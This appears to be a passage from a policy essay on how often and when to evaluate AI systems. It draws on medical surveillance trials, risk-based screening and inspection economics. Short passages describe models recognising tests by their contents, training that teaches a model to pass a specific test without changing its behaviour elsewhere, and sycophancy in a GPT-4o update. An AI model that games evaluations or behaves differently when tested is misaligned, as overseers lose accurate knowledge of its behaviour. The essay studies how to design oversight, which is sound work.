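Other trials have shown clear benefits from screening. In Britain's Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study, researchers invited half of about 68,000 men aged 65 to 74 for a single ultrasound scan. Over the next four years, 65 of the invited men and 113 of the others died of an aneurysm. Early detection gives surgeons time to repair an aneurysm before it bursts, which is far better than treating it afterwards.

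The US National Lung Screening Trial assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. Deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower in the CT group, or about one death avoided for every 320 people screened. The result differs from that of IFCT-0302, which also compared CT with X-rays, because screening often finds a new tumour while it is still in one place and a surgeon can remove it. A cancer that returns after surgery has often spread already, so a surgeon is less likely to be able to remove it even if it is found sooner.

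IFCT-0302 contains a hint of this difference. Doctors found new, separate lung cancers in 40 patients in the CT group, 33 of whom had no symptoms yet, and in 27 patients in the X-ray group, 13 of whom had no symptoms yet. Screening helps surgeons cure this kind of tumour, but fewer than one patient in 20 developed one, too few to change survival much across the whole trial.

Bowel cancer may have a similar exception. Mokhles and colleagues note that one early trial reported better survival with intensive follow-up, and that its investigators attributed this to finding treatable cancer left behind after rectal surgery. Two later trials also suggested a benefit when doctors found recurrences with an endoscope. These were exploratory results from small subgroups, so they suggest a possible benefit but don't prove it.

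### What the trials leave open

A trial that finds no clear difference does not show that the difference is zero. In COLOFOL, the confidence interval for the difference in ten-year mortality runs from 4.8 percentage points in favour of more examinations to 2.3 points against. If the true benefit is the observed 1.3 points, giving 77 patients three extra examinations each would prevent one death. Many patients would think that worthwhile. But a trial would need about 37,000 patients, about 15 times as many as COLOFOL had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

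Pooling the trials narrows the range of plausible effects but doesn't settle the question. Sørensen and colleagues express the 2019 Cochrane result as 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a range from 60 fewer to nine more. That range runs from a benefit larger than that of many accepted treatments to a small harm. It excludes the 10-point gain that the early trials suggested, but a gain of two or three points remains possible.

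Some trials test the more practical question of whether less testing is nearly as good. Mammo-50, a British trial, assigned 5,235 women aged 50 or over to yearly or less frequent mammograms (breast X-rays), starting three years after breast cancer surgery. The less frequent mammograms were every two years for women who had kept the breast and every three years after a mastectomy, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual vs less frequent mammographic surveillance in breast cancer patients*. Five-year survival from breast cancer was 98.1% with yearly mammograms and 98.3% with fewer, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Less frequent mammography is non inferior to annual screening* (2025). At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, less frequent testing would lead to roughly six more deaths per 1,000 women.

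The answers may also change as treatment improves or as doctors learn which patients to watch. *ctDNA-Guided Surveillance Leads to Increased Curative-Intent Treatment After Recurrence in Nonmetastatic CRC* (Ryan, 2025) reports that tests for tumour DNA found recurrences of bowel cancer sooner and that more patients then had treatment meant to cure them. That is encouraging, but the FACS trial also led to more curative surgery without a clear gain in survival.

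Researchers plan to assign 952 patients with cancers of the oesophagus and stomach to more or less intensive surveillance in a trial called SARONG-II. Veeva's *Surveillance after resection of oesophageal and gastric cancer* describes an earlier observational study that found no overall survival benefit from yearly scans. But patients with less advanced tumours seemed to live longer with the scans, perhaps because doctors could do more for them.

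### Whether anyone can act on an AI finding

Developers can often quickly repair a hosted model, which runs on computers they control. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. When an update causes a fault, finding it a week earlier can therefore prevent about a week of harm.

Earlier detection can also stop a fault from growing. The routing fault in Claude affected few requests for more than three weeks before another change made it much worse. If Anthropic had found and fixed it during those weeks, users would have avoided the worst of it.

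Going back to an old version helps only if that version doesn't have the same flaw, and a weakness from training may be present in every version the developer still runs. In that case, the developer can block some requests, remove a tool, limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model. Withdrawing a hosted model always stops the harm on the developer's own service. However, a company whose customers depend on the model may be unwilling to withdraw it, and then finding the flaw earlier would not change the outcome.

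In the Hugging Face case, an alert came two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. More frequent tests might only have given them more alerts to dismiss. A rule about who must stop an evaluation after such an alert could have changed the outcome, or a way for the staff to learn what another team had seen in May.

Released weights are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it. Finding a problem after release may still be useful, because companies that offer the model as a service can add safeguards, possible victims can prepare, and the developer can decide not to release its next model in the same way. Even so, the best time to find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model is before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

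Some flaws have no known repair, even in a hosted model. A developer may know that some share of attacks gets past its safeguards but have no way to stop those attacks without also blocking many legitimate requests. Measuring that share weekly instead of quarterly will not reduce it, but the measurements could still change the outcome if the developer would restrict or withdraw the model once the share passed some limit.

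| Finding | What the developer can do | Value of finding it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a hosted model | Restore the previous version | High, because the harm stops for everyone |
| New way past a hosted model's safeguards | Block the technique and suspend the accounts that use it | High if the block works; less if attackers adapt quickly |
| Dangerous ability in a hosted model | Add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model | High if the developer is willing to act |
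| Flaw in every version, with no known repair | Warn users, restrict risky uses or withdraw the model | Low unless the developer would restrict or withdraw it |
| Dangerous ability in released weights | Warn others and change plans for the next release | Low for existing copies; high before release |

The square-root rule can take this into account. Let f be the share of the continuing harm that a discovery allows the developer to prevent. Only that share depends on the interval, so:

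T = √(2c/(λfd))

The best interval of 73 days in the earlier example assumes that finding a problem prevents all further harm. If it prevents a quarter of that harm, the best interval is 146 days, and if it prevents a tenth, about 231 days. As this fraction, f, approaches zero, the best interval grows without limit, and the developer should spend the money on repairs or testing before release.

Slow repairs also add to the harm. If each repair takes 90 days and the problem continues in the meantime, the delay costs about $6.2 million a year in the example, more than testing and undetected harm combined. Cutting the repair time to 30 days would save about $4.1 million. Halving the interval between tests would raise the total cost, because 73 days was already the best interval. A developer with slow repairs should therefore consider speeding them up before adding more tests.

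Repairs can also do harm, as chemotherapy can. For example, training a model to pass a test it failed may teach it to recognise that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The problem would then remain, and the developer would be less likely to notice it because the model now passes the test.

Before running a test, developers can check for most of these difficulties by writing down, for each likely result, what they would do, who could order it and how long it would take. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the test will not change the outcome, although they may still learn something useful for the next model.

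### When the medical results carry over to AI

The disappointing trials are most relevant to a developer who already tests regularly and is thinking of testing more. They don't support giving up re-evaluation altogether. COLOFOL compared five examinations with two, and many patients in the minimum group in FACS could still have a scheduled scan. BOSS compared scheduled examinations with none, but most patients without a schedule had an examination anyway.

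The results apply best to AI systems when a problem has no effective remedy or when the remedy works just as well later. They also apply when users would quickly notice and report the problem, because a scheduled test then saves little time. An obvious fault in a popular chatbot may produce thousands of complaints within hours, so reading complaints faster would probably help the developer more than testing weekly instead of monthly.

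These results don't carry over to a reversible fault that nobody would report. If a hosted model occasionally gives convincing but dangerous medical advice, users may not realise anything is wrong, and each day of delay exposes more people. Once the developer knows, it can correct the model for every user. The results also don't carry over to an ability approaching a danger threshold, because the developer can add safeguards before the harm occurs but may be unable to undo it afterwards.

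One evaluation of a hosted model can protect all its users, whereas an extra scan in COLOFOL could help only one patient. Suppose an extra evaluation costs $0.5 million and has only a 5% chance of finding a problem early enough to prevent $20 million of harm. On average, it would prevent $1 million of harm, twice its cost. But withdrawing the model unnecessarily would also affect every user, so the developer should subtract the expected cost of false alarms from that benefit.

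A developer can roughly check all these estimates against past incidents by asking, for each one, what it would have done if it had known a week earlier and how much harm that would have prevented. Knowing about the sycophantic GPT-4o on the first day instead of the third might have shortened the five-day incident by about two days. For the Hugging Face breach, the benefit of knowing earlier depends on whether anyone would have stopped the evaluation. A developer has good reason to test sooner if most of its incidents are like the GPT-4o case, but it should first change how it responds to alerts if most are like the Hugging Face breach.

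## Choose what sets the date: risk level, events or surprise

Once a developer knows that finding a problem sooner would help, it has to decide what sets the date of the next test. The simplest method is a fixed calendar with the same interval for every system. This is easy to plan and to check, but it wastes tests on systems that rarely go wrong, doesn't adjust for recent changes, and lets people prepare for the test. The developer can instead set the date based on risk, events or partly on chance.

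### Test riskier systems more often

Bladder cancer often comes back after treatment, so doctors keep inspecting the bladder with a camera (cystoscopy). In the 1980s the standard interval was 13, 26 or 52 weeks, depending only on how long ago the last tumour had appeared. In *Efficient Scheduling of Cystoscopies in Monitoring for Recurrent Bladder Cancer*, Kent, Shachter and colleagues (1989) instead scheduled a fixed number of visits, 5.4 a week for every 100 patients, according to each patient's risk. They estimated that risk from how many tumours the patient had already had and how advanced and aggressive those were. High-risk patients would return after 9 to 11 weeks and low-risk patients after 30 to 40. They calculated that a potentially invasive tumour would go undetected for an average of eight weeks, compared with 11 under the standard schedule.

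This was a calculation for a model clinic, not a trial, and it assumed that a shorter delay prevents illness, which trials of follow-up in several other cancers have mostly failed to show. But the method of allocating tests works for anything that fails at a known rate. Suppose problems begin in one system at a rate of λ a year and the developer tests it n times a year. The expected time with an undetected problem is λ/(2n), and one more test a year shortens it by about λ/(2n²). A developer with a fixed number of tests should move them between systems until this gain is the same for every system, which happens when n is proportional to √λ.

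For example, a developer has ten products and can run 24 tests a year. Two of the products each have a problem twice a year, and the other eight each have one every eight years.

| | Same interval for all | Interval set by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-risk products | Every 5 months | Every 2 months |
| Eight low-risk products | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
| Average delay for a high-risk product | 2.5 months | 1 month |
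| Average delay for a low-risk product | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Average delay for all problems | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |

The average delay falls by 36% with no extra tests. Users of the low-risk products do a little worse, so the developer should be fairly confident about which products are low-risk. If a problem would do more harm in some products than in others, each product's λ should be multiplied by the harm a problem in it would do.

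### How doctors set eye examinations by risk

Diabetes can cause retinopathy, which is damage to the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Timely treatment can often save the patient's sight, and guidelines have long recommended an examination every year. Nathan, Bebu and colleagues (2017), in *Frequency of Evidence-Based Screening for Retinopathy in Type 1 Diabetes*, asked how long each patient could safely wait between examinations. They used about 24,000 examinations of about 1,400 people, collected over three decades, to build a Markov model, which estimates the chance of moving from one stage of disease to another in a given time. They then chose intervals that kept the chance of reaching a stage that needs prompt treatment at about 5%.

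| Present state of the eye | Next examination |
|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 4 years |
| Mild | 3 years |
| Moderate | 6 months |
| Severe, but not yet at the stage that needs prompt treatment | 3 months |

The risk also depended on blood sugar. Among patients with no retinopathy, the chance of reaching the dangerous stage was 1.0% over five years if their average blood sugar was well controlled, and 4.3% over three years if it was high. Over 20 years, the schedule would need 58% fewer examinations than yearly screening. *Fewer exams and better eye health?* (2017), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, estimates that this would mean about eight fewer examinations per patient and a saving of about $1 billion. According to the release, doctors should also find advanced disease sooner, because the patients in most danger would no longer wait a year.

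*Use of personalised risk-based screening schedules to optimise workload and sojourn time* measured how much risk varied between patients under an existing screening programme's schedule. Patients with type 1 diabetes and no retinopathy had a 0.6% chance of needing referral to a specialist by their next yearly visit, compared with 3.6% for those with mild retinopathy. Patients with moderate retinopathy had a 7.1% chance, even though they were already seen every six months. To bring every group's risk to about 3.6%, the programme could have seen patients with no retinopathy about every six years and those with moderate retinopathy every three months.

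Patients with mild retinopathy would get quite different intervals under the two studies. In the screening programme, about 10% of them would need referral within three years, twice the limit that Nathan and colleagues accepted for the same period. The patients differed, but the researchers also counted different events, since doctors refer many people before the disease becomes dangerous. An AI developer faces the same choice of whether to measure risk against the threshold for adding safeguards or against an earlier warning level, which will always need a shorter interval.

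### Two trials of risk-based intervals

Both eye studies relied on modelling. *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Liverpool that assigned 4,534 people with diabetes either to yearly screening or to an interval of 6, 12 or 24 months. A computer used the patient's eye health, age, years with diabetes, blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol to choose the longest interval that kept the chance of a positive result below 2.5%, a limit the researchers had agreed with a group of patients. It recalculated the risk at every visit.

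About 82% of the individualised group started on the two-year interval. Over two years the group attended 43% fewer screenings, and the health service saved about £17 per person, or 20% of the cost. Screening found sight-threatening disease in 1.4% of this group and 1.7% of the yearly group. Quality of life was about the same.

Broadbent and colleagues conclude that the longer intervals are safe, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They had decided in advance to accept a detection rate up to 1.5 percentage points lower, which is nearly the whole rate in the yearly group. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, individual schedules would find 1.1 fewer cases per 100 people. The trial also lasted only two years, so most low-risk patients had just one screening after joining.

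High-risk patients were less likely to keep their first appointment when it came after six months instead of a year (72% against 77%), although the difference could be due to chance. The shorter interval seems to have helped anyway, because 89% of them attended at least once within a year. Patients' risk also changed over time, and the computer later lengthened the interval for 30% of the high-risk patients and changed it for 59% of the medium-risk patients.

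In WISDOM, a much larger American trial of breast screening, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to yearly mammograms or to a plan based on their genes, breast density and medical history (*Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, December 2025).

| Risk level | Share of the risk-based group | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | A mammogram or an MRI scan every six months, in turn |
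| Elevated | 8% | A mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | A mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | 27% | No screening until age 50 or until the risk rises |

After a median of about five years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the yearly group had developed a fairly advanced cancer (stage IIB or worse). The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out more than about four extra such cancers per 100,000 women a year under the risk-based plan. None of the women in the highest-risk group had a cancer this advanced.

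The researchers had also hoped that the risk-based approach would reduce biopsies, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample, but it did not. The risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies and the yearly group had 943. Use of MRI rose by about half. Mammograms fell by only 8%, partly because many women who were told to wait had one anyway.

The yearly group did not follow its schedule either. The researchers recorded 34,751 mammograms in 73,703 woman-years, or fewer than one every two years. The two sets of advice in WISDOM therefore led to rather similar amounts of screening, so the trial is weak evidence about what would happen if women followed the plans. It does suggest that many people like risk-based screening. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* (Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of the 18,031 women who preferred to choose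 their own schedule chose the risk-based one. In Liverpool, by contrast, 19% of the people invited said they wanted to stay on yearly screening or did not want their interval to change.

### Sorting AI systems by risk

A developer could sort its systems into risk groups by how close their latest results are to a danger threshold, what their tools allow them to do, how many people use them and whether it could withdraw them. After each test, it should sort them again, as the Liverpool computer did. A replacement model should start in the highest-risk group that seems plausible, because the old model's results are weak evidence about it.

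Sorting AI systems by risk will be cruder than sorting patients. Broadbent and colleagues built their risk calculator from five years of records on 11,806 people, but it still missed a third of those who would have a positive result within a year. No AI developer has records of known faults on that scale. The evidence can probably support only two or three broad risk groups, and even the lowest-risk group needs a maximum interval between evaluations.

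Relying on obvious signs of risk can also miss high-risk cases. About 30% of the WISDOM participants with a high-risk gene variant reported no family history of breast cancer, so doctors who relied on family history would have missed them. Similarly, a customer-service assistant may look harmless even though it runs on a very capable model and can read a company's files. The developer should test what each system can do before putting it in a low-risk group.

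### Test when something happens

Scheduling by risk group still leaves a system untested between dates, however much it changes. Brundage and colleagues address this by proposing three audit speeds, matching each kind of check to how quickly the thing it examines changes.

The yearly or half-yearly review of governance and safety culture would also cover security, model release rules and incident response plans. It might have found the poor communication behind the Hugging Face breach, because that was a problem with how the company worked rather than with any one model.

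Training runs, releases, further training and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Reviewers would check whether the company had applied its safeguards and made reasonable decisions. Such a review works only if it includes the right tests, and OpenAI's launch evaluations of the GPT-4o update did not include them.

The automated checks of live behaviour would log each change and raise an alert when the system moved outside the limits the auditors had approved. Brundage and colleagues add that speed of change should not be the only consideration, because something that changes slowly may still deserve frequent attention if a mistake there would be disastrous.

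In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) weigh similar choices for internal audit, a department that checks a company's controls and reports to its board.

| Frequency | In favour | Against | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Normal professional practice; staff can plan for it | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit | Governance and stable technical systems |
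| Every three or six months | Weaknesses last for less time | Each audit can take weeks and draws staff away from safety work | Models and fast-changing controls, especially after a serious incident |
| After an event | Auditors look at the problem when it matters | Gives limited assurance and burdens staff who may already be handling an incident | Important developments outside the plan |
| Continuous | Finds problems almost at once, with little work for the staff under audit | Costly to build, handles sensitive data, and somebody must check the audit software too | Logging, access controls and similar systems |

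Gomez and colleagues argue that results about a model go out of date fastest and results about governance slowest. At the time, major models were appearing about every 110 days, so about three would arrive between yearly audits. But they don't recommend that companies audit everything quarterly. Such a schedule is rare even in other high-risk industries, partly because repeated interviews and document requests wear staff out.

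Auditors also separate how often they examine something from how often they revise the list of things to examine. Professional standards call for a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance suggests reviewing it every quarter. Two disclosures in 2025 show the danger of waiting. In August, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work, so auditors still following a plan from the summer would have been examining the wrong threat.

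A review after an event can take longer than the event itself. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, whereas the GPT-4o episode lasted about five days. A developer therefore needs a short test it can run the same day, and should keep the longer review for finding out why the problem occurred and whether the repair worked.

### Certificates that lapse

A company that passes an audit may keep citing the result long after the system has changed. Brundage and colleagues would prevent this by making each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. When one of those conditions changes materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviews the change. A simpler certificate would expire on a fixed date.

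Other industries already do something similar. Companies with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems change far more often than airlines do, and some of the changes are subtle. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about coming changes, but they also caution auditors against overreacting.

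Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a year and a full test costs $500,000. Running the full test after every change would cost $50 million a year. Running a $20,000 automated test after every change, and the full test after only the six most important ones, would cost $5 million.

Testing after events can also allow scheduled tests to be less frequent. In the earlier example, the best interval was 73 days. Suppose that 80% of problems come from changes the developer knows about, and that it catches all of these with an immediate test. Scheduled tests then have to catch only the remaining fifth, and the best interval rises to 163 days. If the immediate tests catch only half of the problems that come from known changes, the best interval is 94 days. Scheduled tests are still necessary in either case, because some problems arise without an event to trigger a test, such as when users slowly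 discover better prompts.

### What counts as a material change

Financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material, but nobody has agreed on one for AI. Brundage and colleagues mention the size of a change in capability as one possible measure but don't specify a threshold. A workable definition is that a change is material if it could reasonably make a conclusion of the last evaluation false. Whether a change is material then depends on what the evaluation concluded. For example, a new web-search tool matters a great deal to a finding that the model can't obtain current information about software vulnerabilities, but hardly at all to a finding about how the model answers questions on self-harm.

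The examples below apply this definition. They are judgements, and a developer could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere.

| Change | Material? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | Yes | Dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and safeguards |
| A tool that lets the model run code, spend money or act in other software | Yes | Tasks that use the tool, and attempts to misuse it |
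| A weaker safeguard, or access for users who were previously excluded | Yes | The safeguard, and the requests those users are likely to make |
| A much longer limit on text or working time | Yes | Long tasks that the old limit made impossible |
| Someone publishes a new way past a safeguard | Yes, although the system is the same | The safeguard, using the new technique |
| New standing instructions | If a quick test shows a difference larger than the noise | Whatever the quick test suggests has changed |
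| New servers, compilers or ways of routing requests | If answers differ before and after | Quality and safeguards on each type of server |
| New kinds of use | If their share of traffic passes a set limit | Conversations like the new ones |
| New prices or page layout | Usually not | Nothing, unless they bring in different users |

The length limit and the traffic change that harmed Claude are a reason to run a quick test even after changes that look trivial.

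Small changes can also add up, as they did in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A developer that compares each version only with the one before may never see a difference large enough to act on. It should instead compare each new version with the last one that had a full test, and repeat the full test when either the accumulated difference or the number of changes reaches a preset limit.

Some triggers involve no change to the product. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after safety incidents, unexpected gains in ability, gaps in logs or a release made without the required approval. An unapproved release is evidence about the people who run the system, so retesting the model would not address the concern.

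Someone also has to decide whether a change meets one of the triggers. If the team that wants to release a change also decides whether it is material, it has an obvious reason to call the change minor. Another team, or the outside auditor, could review a random sample of the changes that developers classed as minor. If many turn out to be material, the definition of "minor" is too loose.

### When to keep the date secret

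Unlike a tumour, a company can prepare for an inspection, for example by tightening its safeguards for that week. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses a mathematical model to work out when an inspector should announce the date.

In their model, a company's quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but it is costly and nobody outside the company can see it. A regulator pays for each inspection and publishes the result, which reveals the company's true quality. The company cares about its reputation, so inspections encourage it to make an effort. They also give the regulator information that is useful in itself, for example to prevent an accident.

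If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates. Just after an inspection it already knows the company's quality, so it learns more by waiting until that quality has had time to change. The paper on this model gives the example of aircraft maintenance, where some checks are due every 400 to 600 flight hours.

If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance every day. On a fixed schedule, the company has little reason to try hard just after an inspection and a strong reason just before the next. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive steady with the fewest inspections. Restaurant hygiene checks often work this way.

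When both purposes matter, the best policy starts with a "holiday", a fixed period after each inspection during which the company cannot be inspected again. When it ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and moves the rest into a pool, from which it picks companies to inspect at random.

Surprise inspections take longer, on average, to catch a new problem than equally frequent inspections on fixed dates. If an inspection is equally likely every day and the average gap is 73 days, a problem that begins today will wait an average of 73 days for the next inspection, no matter when the last one was. With evenly spaced fixed dates, the average wait is half that. The table compares four schedules that each average five perfect tests a year.

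| Schedule | Average detection delay | What the company can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Every 73 days | 37 days | Every date |
| One random day in each 73-day period | 43 days | After a test, that the next will not come until a new period starts |
| No tests for 36 days, then the same chance every day | 46 days | That it has 36 days free after each test |
| The same chance every day | 73 days | Nothing |

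Testing at completely random times doubles the delay, and making up for that would take ten tests a year instead of five. Testing on one random day in each period adds only six days to the delay. This looks like a sensible compromise for most outside evaluators, although a company tested early in a period could relax until the next period began.

Other economic models give different answers because they make different assumptions about the company. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, considers an employee whose project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and who loses the job if an inspection catches them not working. Random inspections are best if work mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic ones are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Maintaining an AI system's safeguards mostly delays breakdowns, which favours random inspections. Research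 on a new safeguard is closer to speeding up a breakthrough, which favours periodic ones.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company that can report its own failures. In the model, fixed periodic inspections achieve the highest possible compliance, and the inspector suspends them while the company admits to a problem. So the case for surprise is weaker where a developer has good reason to be honest about incidents. In practice a regulator can't be sure of that, but an occasional random test would show whether the reports were complete.

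All these models leave out difficulties that AI evaluators face. Varas and colleagues, for instance, assume that an inspection reveals quality perfectly, but a real evaluation is noisy and may miss some problems. The models are more useful for deciding what a secret date should achieve than for calculating an exact schedule.

### A trial of surprise inspections

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of surprise inspections. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 agreed to take part. Inspectors visited 12 without warning and 11 on announced dates to see whether they met national standards. The trial found no difference between the groups in how well they met them. If the announced hospitals had been hiding problems, the surprise visits should have found more.

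With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured what inspectors found, not whether the possibility of a surprise visit made staff more careful all year, the main benefit in Varas and colleagues' model. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a new Australian study, points out this gap. Surprise visits have been adopted ahead of the evidence. The main American accreditation body introduced them in 2006 because it believed they were right, and Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory after a trial in 2017.

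The Danish result may not apply to AI. A hospital probably can't retrain its nurses or rebuild its wards in a few weeks, so advance notice may not help it much. An AI developer can change a safeguard setting in minutes and change it back after the test. Advance notice is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to cheat than to a hospital, which makes unannounced tests more useful for AI.

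Some AI tests are also easier to keep secret than others. An evaluator can open an ordinary customer account and test the public product on any day without telling anyone. A deep audit needs interviews, documents and special access, so the company will know about it well in advance unless the auditors work there all year. If the company does know in advance, the auditors can still avoid revealing which records they will sample and what they will ask. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests.

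A secret date does not stop a model from recognising a test by its contents. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary use and checking samples of real conversations.

### A rule for combining them

Risk, events and surprise can all feed into one schedule.

1. Give each system a deadline for its next full test, based on its risk. Set a new deadline after every full test, and a shorter one if the risk has risen.
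2. After a material change or a serious incident, immediately test whatever it could have affected. This does not move the deadline unless the developer repeats the full test.
3. Use a known date when the purpose is to learn about the system and the people responsible have nothing to gain by preparing. If preparation could change the result, have someone outside the release team pick a secret day before the deadline.
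4. If these rules give different dates, use the earliest.

Suppose a developer finishes a full test of a high-risk coding assistant on 1 March and sets a 73-day deadline, 13 May, for the next one. On 10 April it gives the assistant a tool for sending email. It tests the tool before customers can use it but keeps the 13 May deadline. On 20 April a researcher publishes a new way to bypass the assistant's safeguards, and the developer tests it the same day. An outside evaluator has secretly picked 2 May to test the public version through a customer account. If the evaluator's results are clearly worse than the developer's, either the tests differ or customers are using a different system from the one that passed in March. The developer should find out which before it relies on the March result again.

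## Decide what to monitor continuously

In randomised trials, continuous monitoring of patients often found more problems without clearly helping patients more. The argument for AI developers to replace periodic tests with continuous monitoring, where they can, is that it appears to close the gaps between tests. If a test misses problems at random, the average delay in finding one is T(1/s − 1/2), which shrinks to zero as the interval T does. Shortening the interval also takes little extra work when software does the checking.

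### Babies' heartbeats during labour

A baby can run short of oxygen during labour, and changes in its heartbeat may warn of this in time for a caesarean. A midwife can listen at intervals with a hand-held device, or a cardiotocography (CTG) machine can continuously record the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions. Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017) combines 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous CTG with listening at intervals. In the table, a risk ratio of 0.50 means the outcome was half as common with continuous CTG.

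| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baby died during or soon after labour | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Baby had seizures | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Child had cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Caesarean | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Birth with forceps or suction | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 |

About one baby in 300 died and one in 500 had seizures, so even trials of this size leave a wide range of possible effects on deaths. Cochrane rates the evidence on seizures as moderate and most of the rest as low quality. Most of the trials took place before 1994.

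*Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, an article by a critic of the practice, estimates that doctors must monitor 667 women continuously to prevent one baby's seizures, and that 15 of those women would have caesareans. If those are extra operations, the estimate implies that fewer than 4% of women would have had a caesarean without continuous monitoring. Caesareans are much more common now, so the number of extra operations could be higher today. The benefit of preventing the seizures is also unclear, because researchers have not fully assessed the long-term effects.

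Many of the extra operations probably result from ambiguous recordings. According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (2026), a normal recording is strong evidence that the baby has enough oxygen, but most unusual patterns are poor evidence that it doesn't. A doctor who sees such a pattern still has to decide whether to operate. Cochrane adds that continuous CTG tends to shift staff's attention from the needs of the woman in labour to interpreting the recording.

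Twelve of the trials changed the instrument as well as the frequency, so they can't show which change led to more caesareans. The remaining trial compared continuous and intermittent use of the same machine in 4,044 women and found no clear difference in caesareans (risk ratio 1.29, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.97). AusDoc's *Intermittent auscultation ‘best’ for fetal monitoring in labour* reports that a later analysis of 33 studies with more than 118,000 patients again found that listening at intervals often did better than more elaborate methods.

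These results are weak evidence about long gaps between tests. Midwives commonly listen every 15 to 30 minutes in the first stage of labour, so continuous recording shortens the average wait to detect a problem by only about 8 to 15 minutes. In the largest trial, every woman also had one-to-one care throughout labour. A developer that now tests every 73 days could find problems about 36 days sooner on average, if live monitoring can reveal them. The warning about ambiguous signals is more relevant to AI, especially where the response to an alert is hard to undo.

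### Implanted heart-rhythm recorders

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows blood clots to form, which can cause a stroke. It often comes and goes, so a short recording may miss it. The LOOP trial in Denmark tested whether continuous recording would prevent strokes. According to *The ABC‐Stroke Risk Score and Effects of Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, researchers enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as diabetes. They randomly assigned a quarter to have a recorder implanted under the skin and the rest to usual care.

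LOOP had a well-organised response to irregular heart rhythms. Staff reviewed them every day, according to *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*. If an episode lasted at least six minutes and two senior cardiologists confirmed it, the patient was offered anticoagulants, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. *Selected Advances in the Anti-arrhythmic Management of Atrial Fibrillation* gives the results after an average of more than five years.

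| | Recorder | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation found | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke, or a clot elsewhere in the body | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

For every 1,000 people, the recorders led about 166 more to start anticoagulants. Eleven fewer people had strokes or clots and eight more had major bleeding, but both differences could be due to chance. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports no clear reduction in disabling or fatal strokes either. Relatively few of the strokes came from clots that formed in the heart, so even perfect detection of atrial fibrillation could have prevented only some of them.

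*Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) compares LOOP with STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial of 28,768 people aged 75 or 76. STROKESTOP invited about half of them to record their own heartbeat twice a day for two weeks. The recordings totalled 14 minutes per person, or 0.0008% of the recording time in LOOP, and detected atrial fibrillation in 3% of participants. After about seven years, the combined rate of stroke, clots, major bleeding and death was 4% lower in the invited group (hazard ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.00), although only 51% of those invited had taken part.

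Svennberg and Braunschweig suggest that less monitoring may be better. A few short recordings mostly detect people whose hearts are irregular much of the time, who face a higher risk of stroke. In effect, this length bias influenced which patients were treated in STROKESTOP. A continuous recorder also picks up brief episodes that may never do harm.

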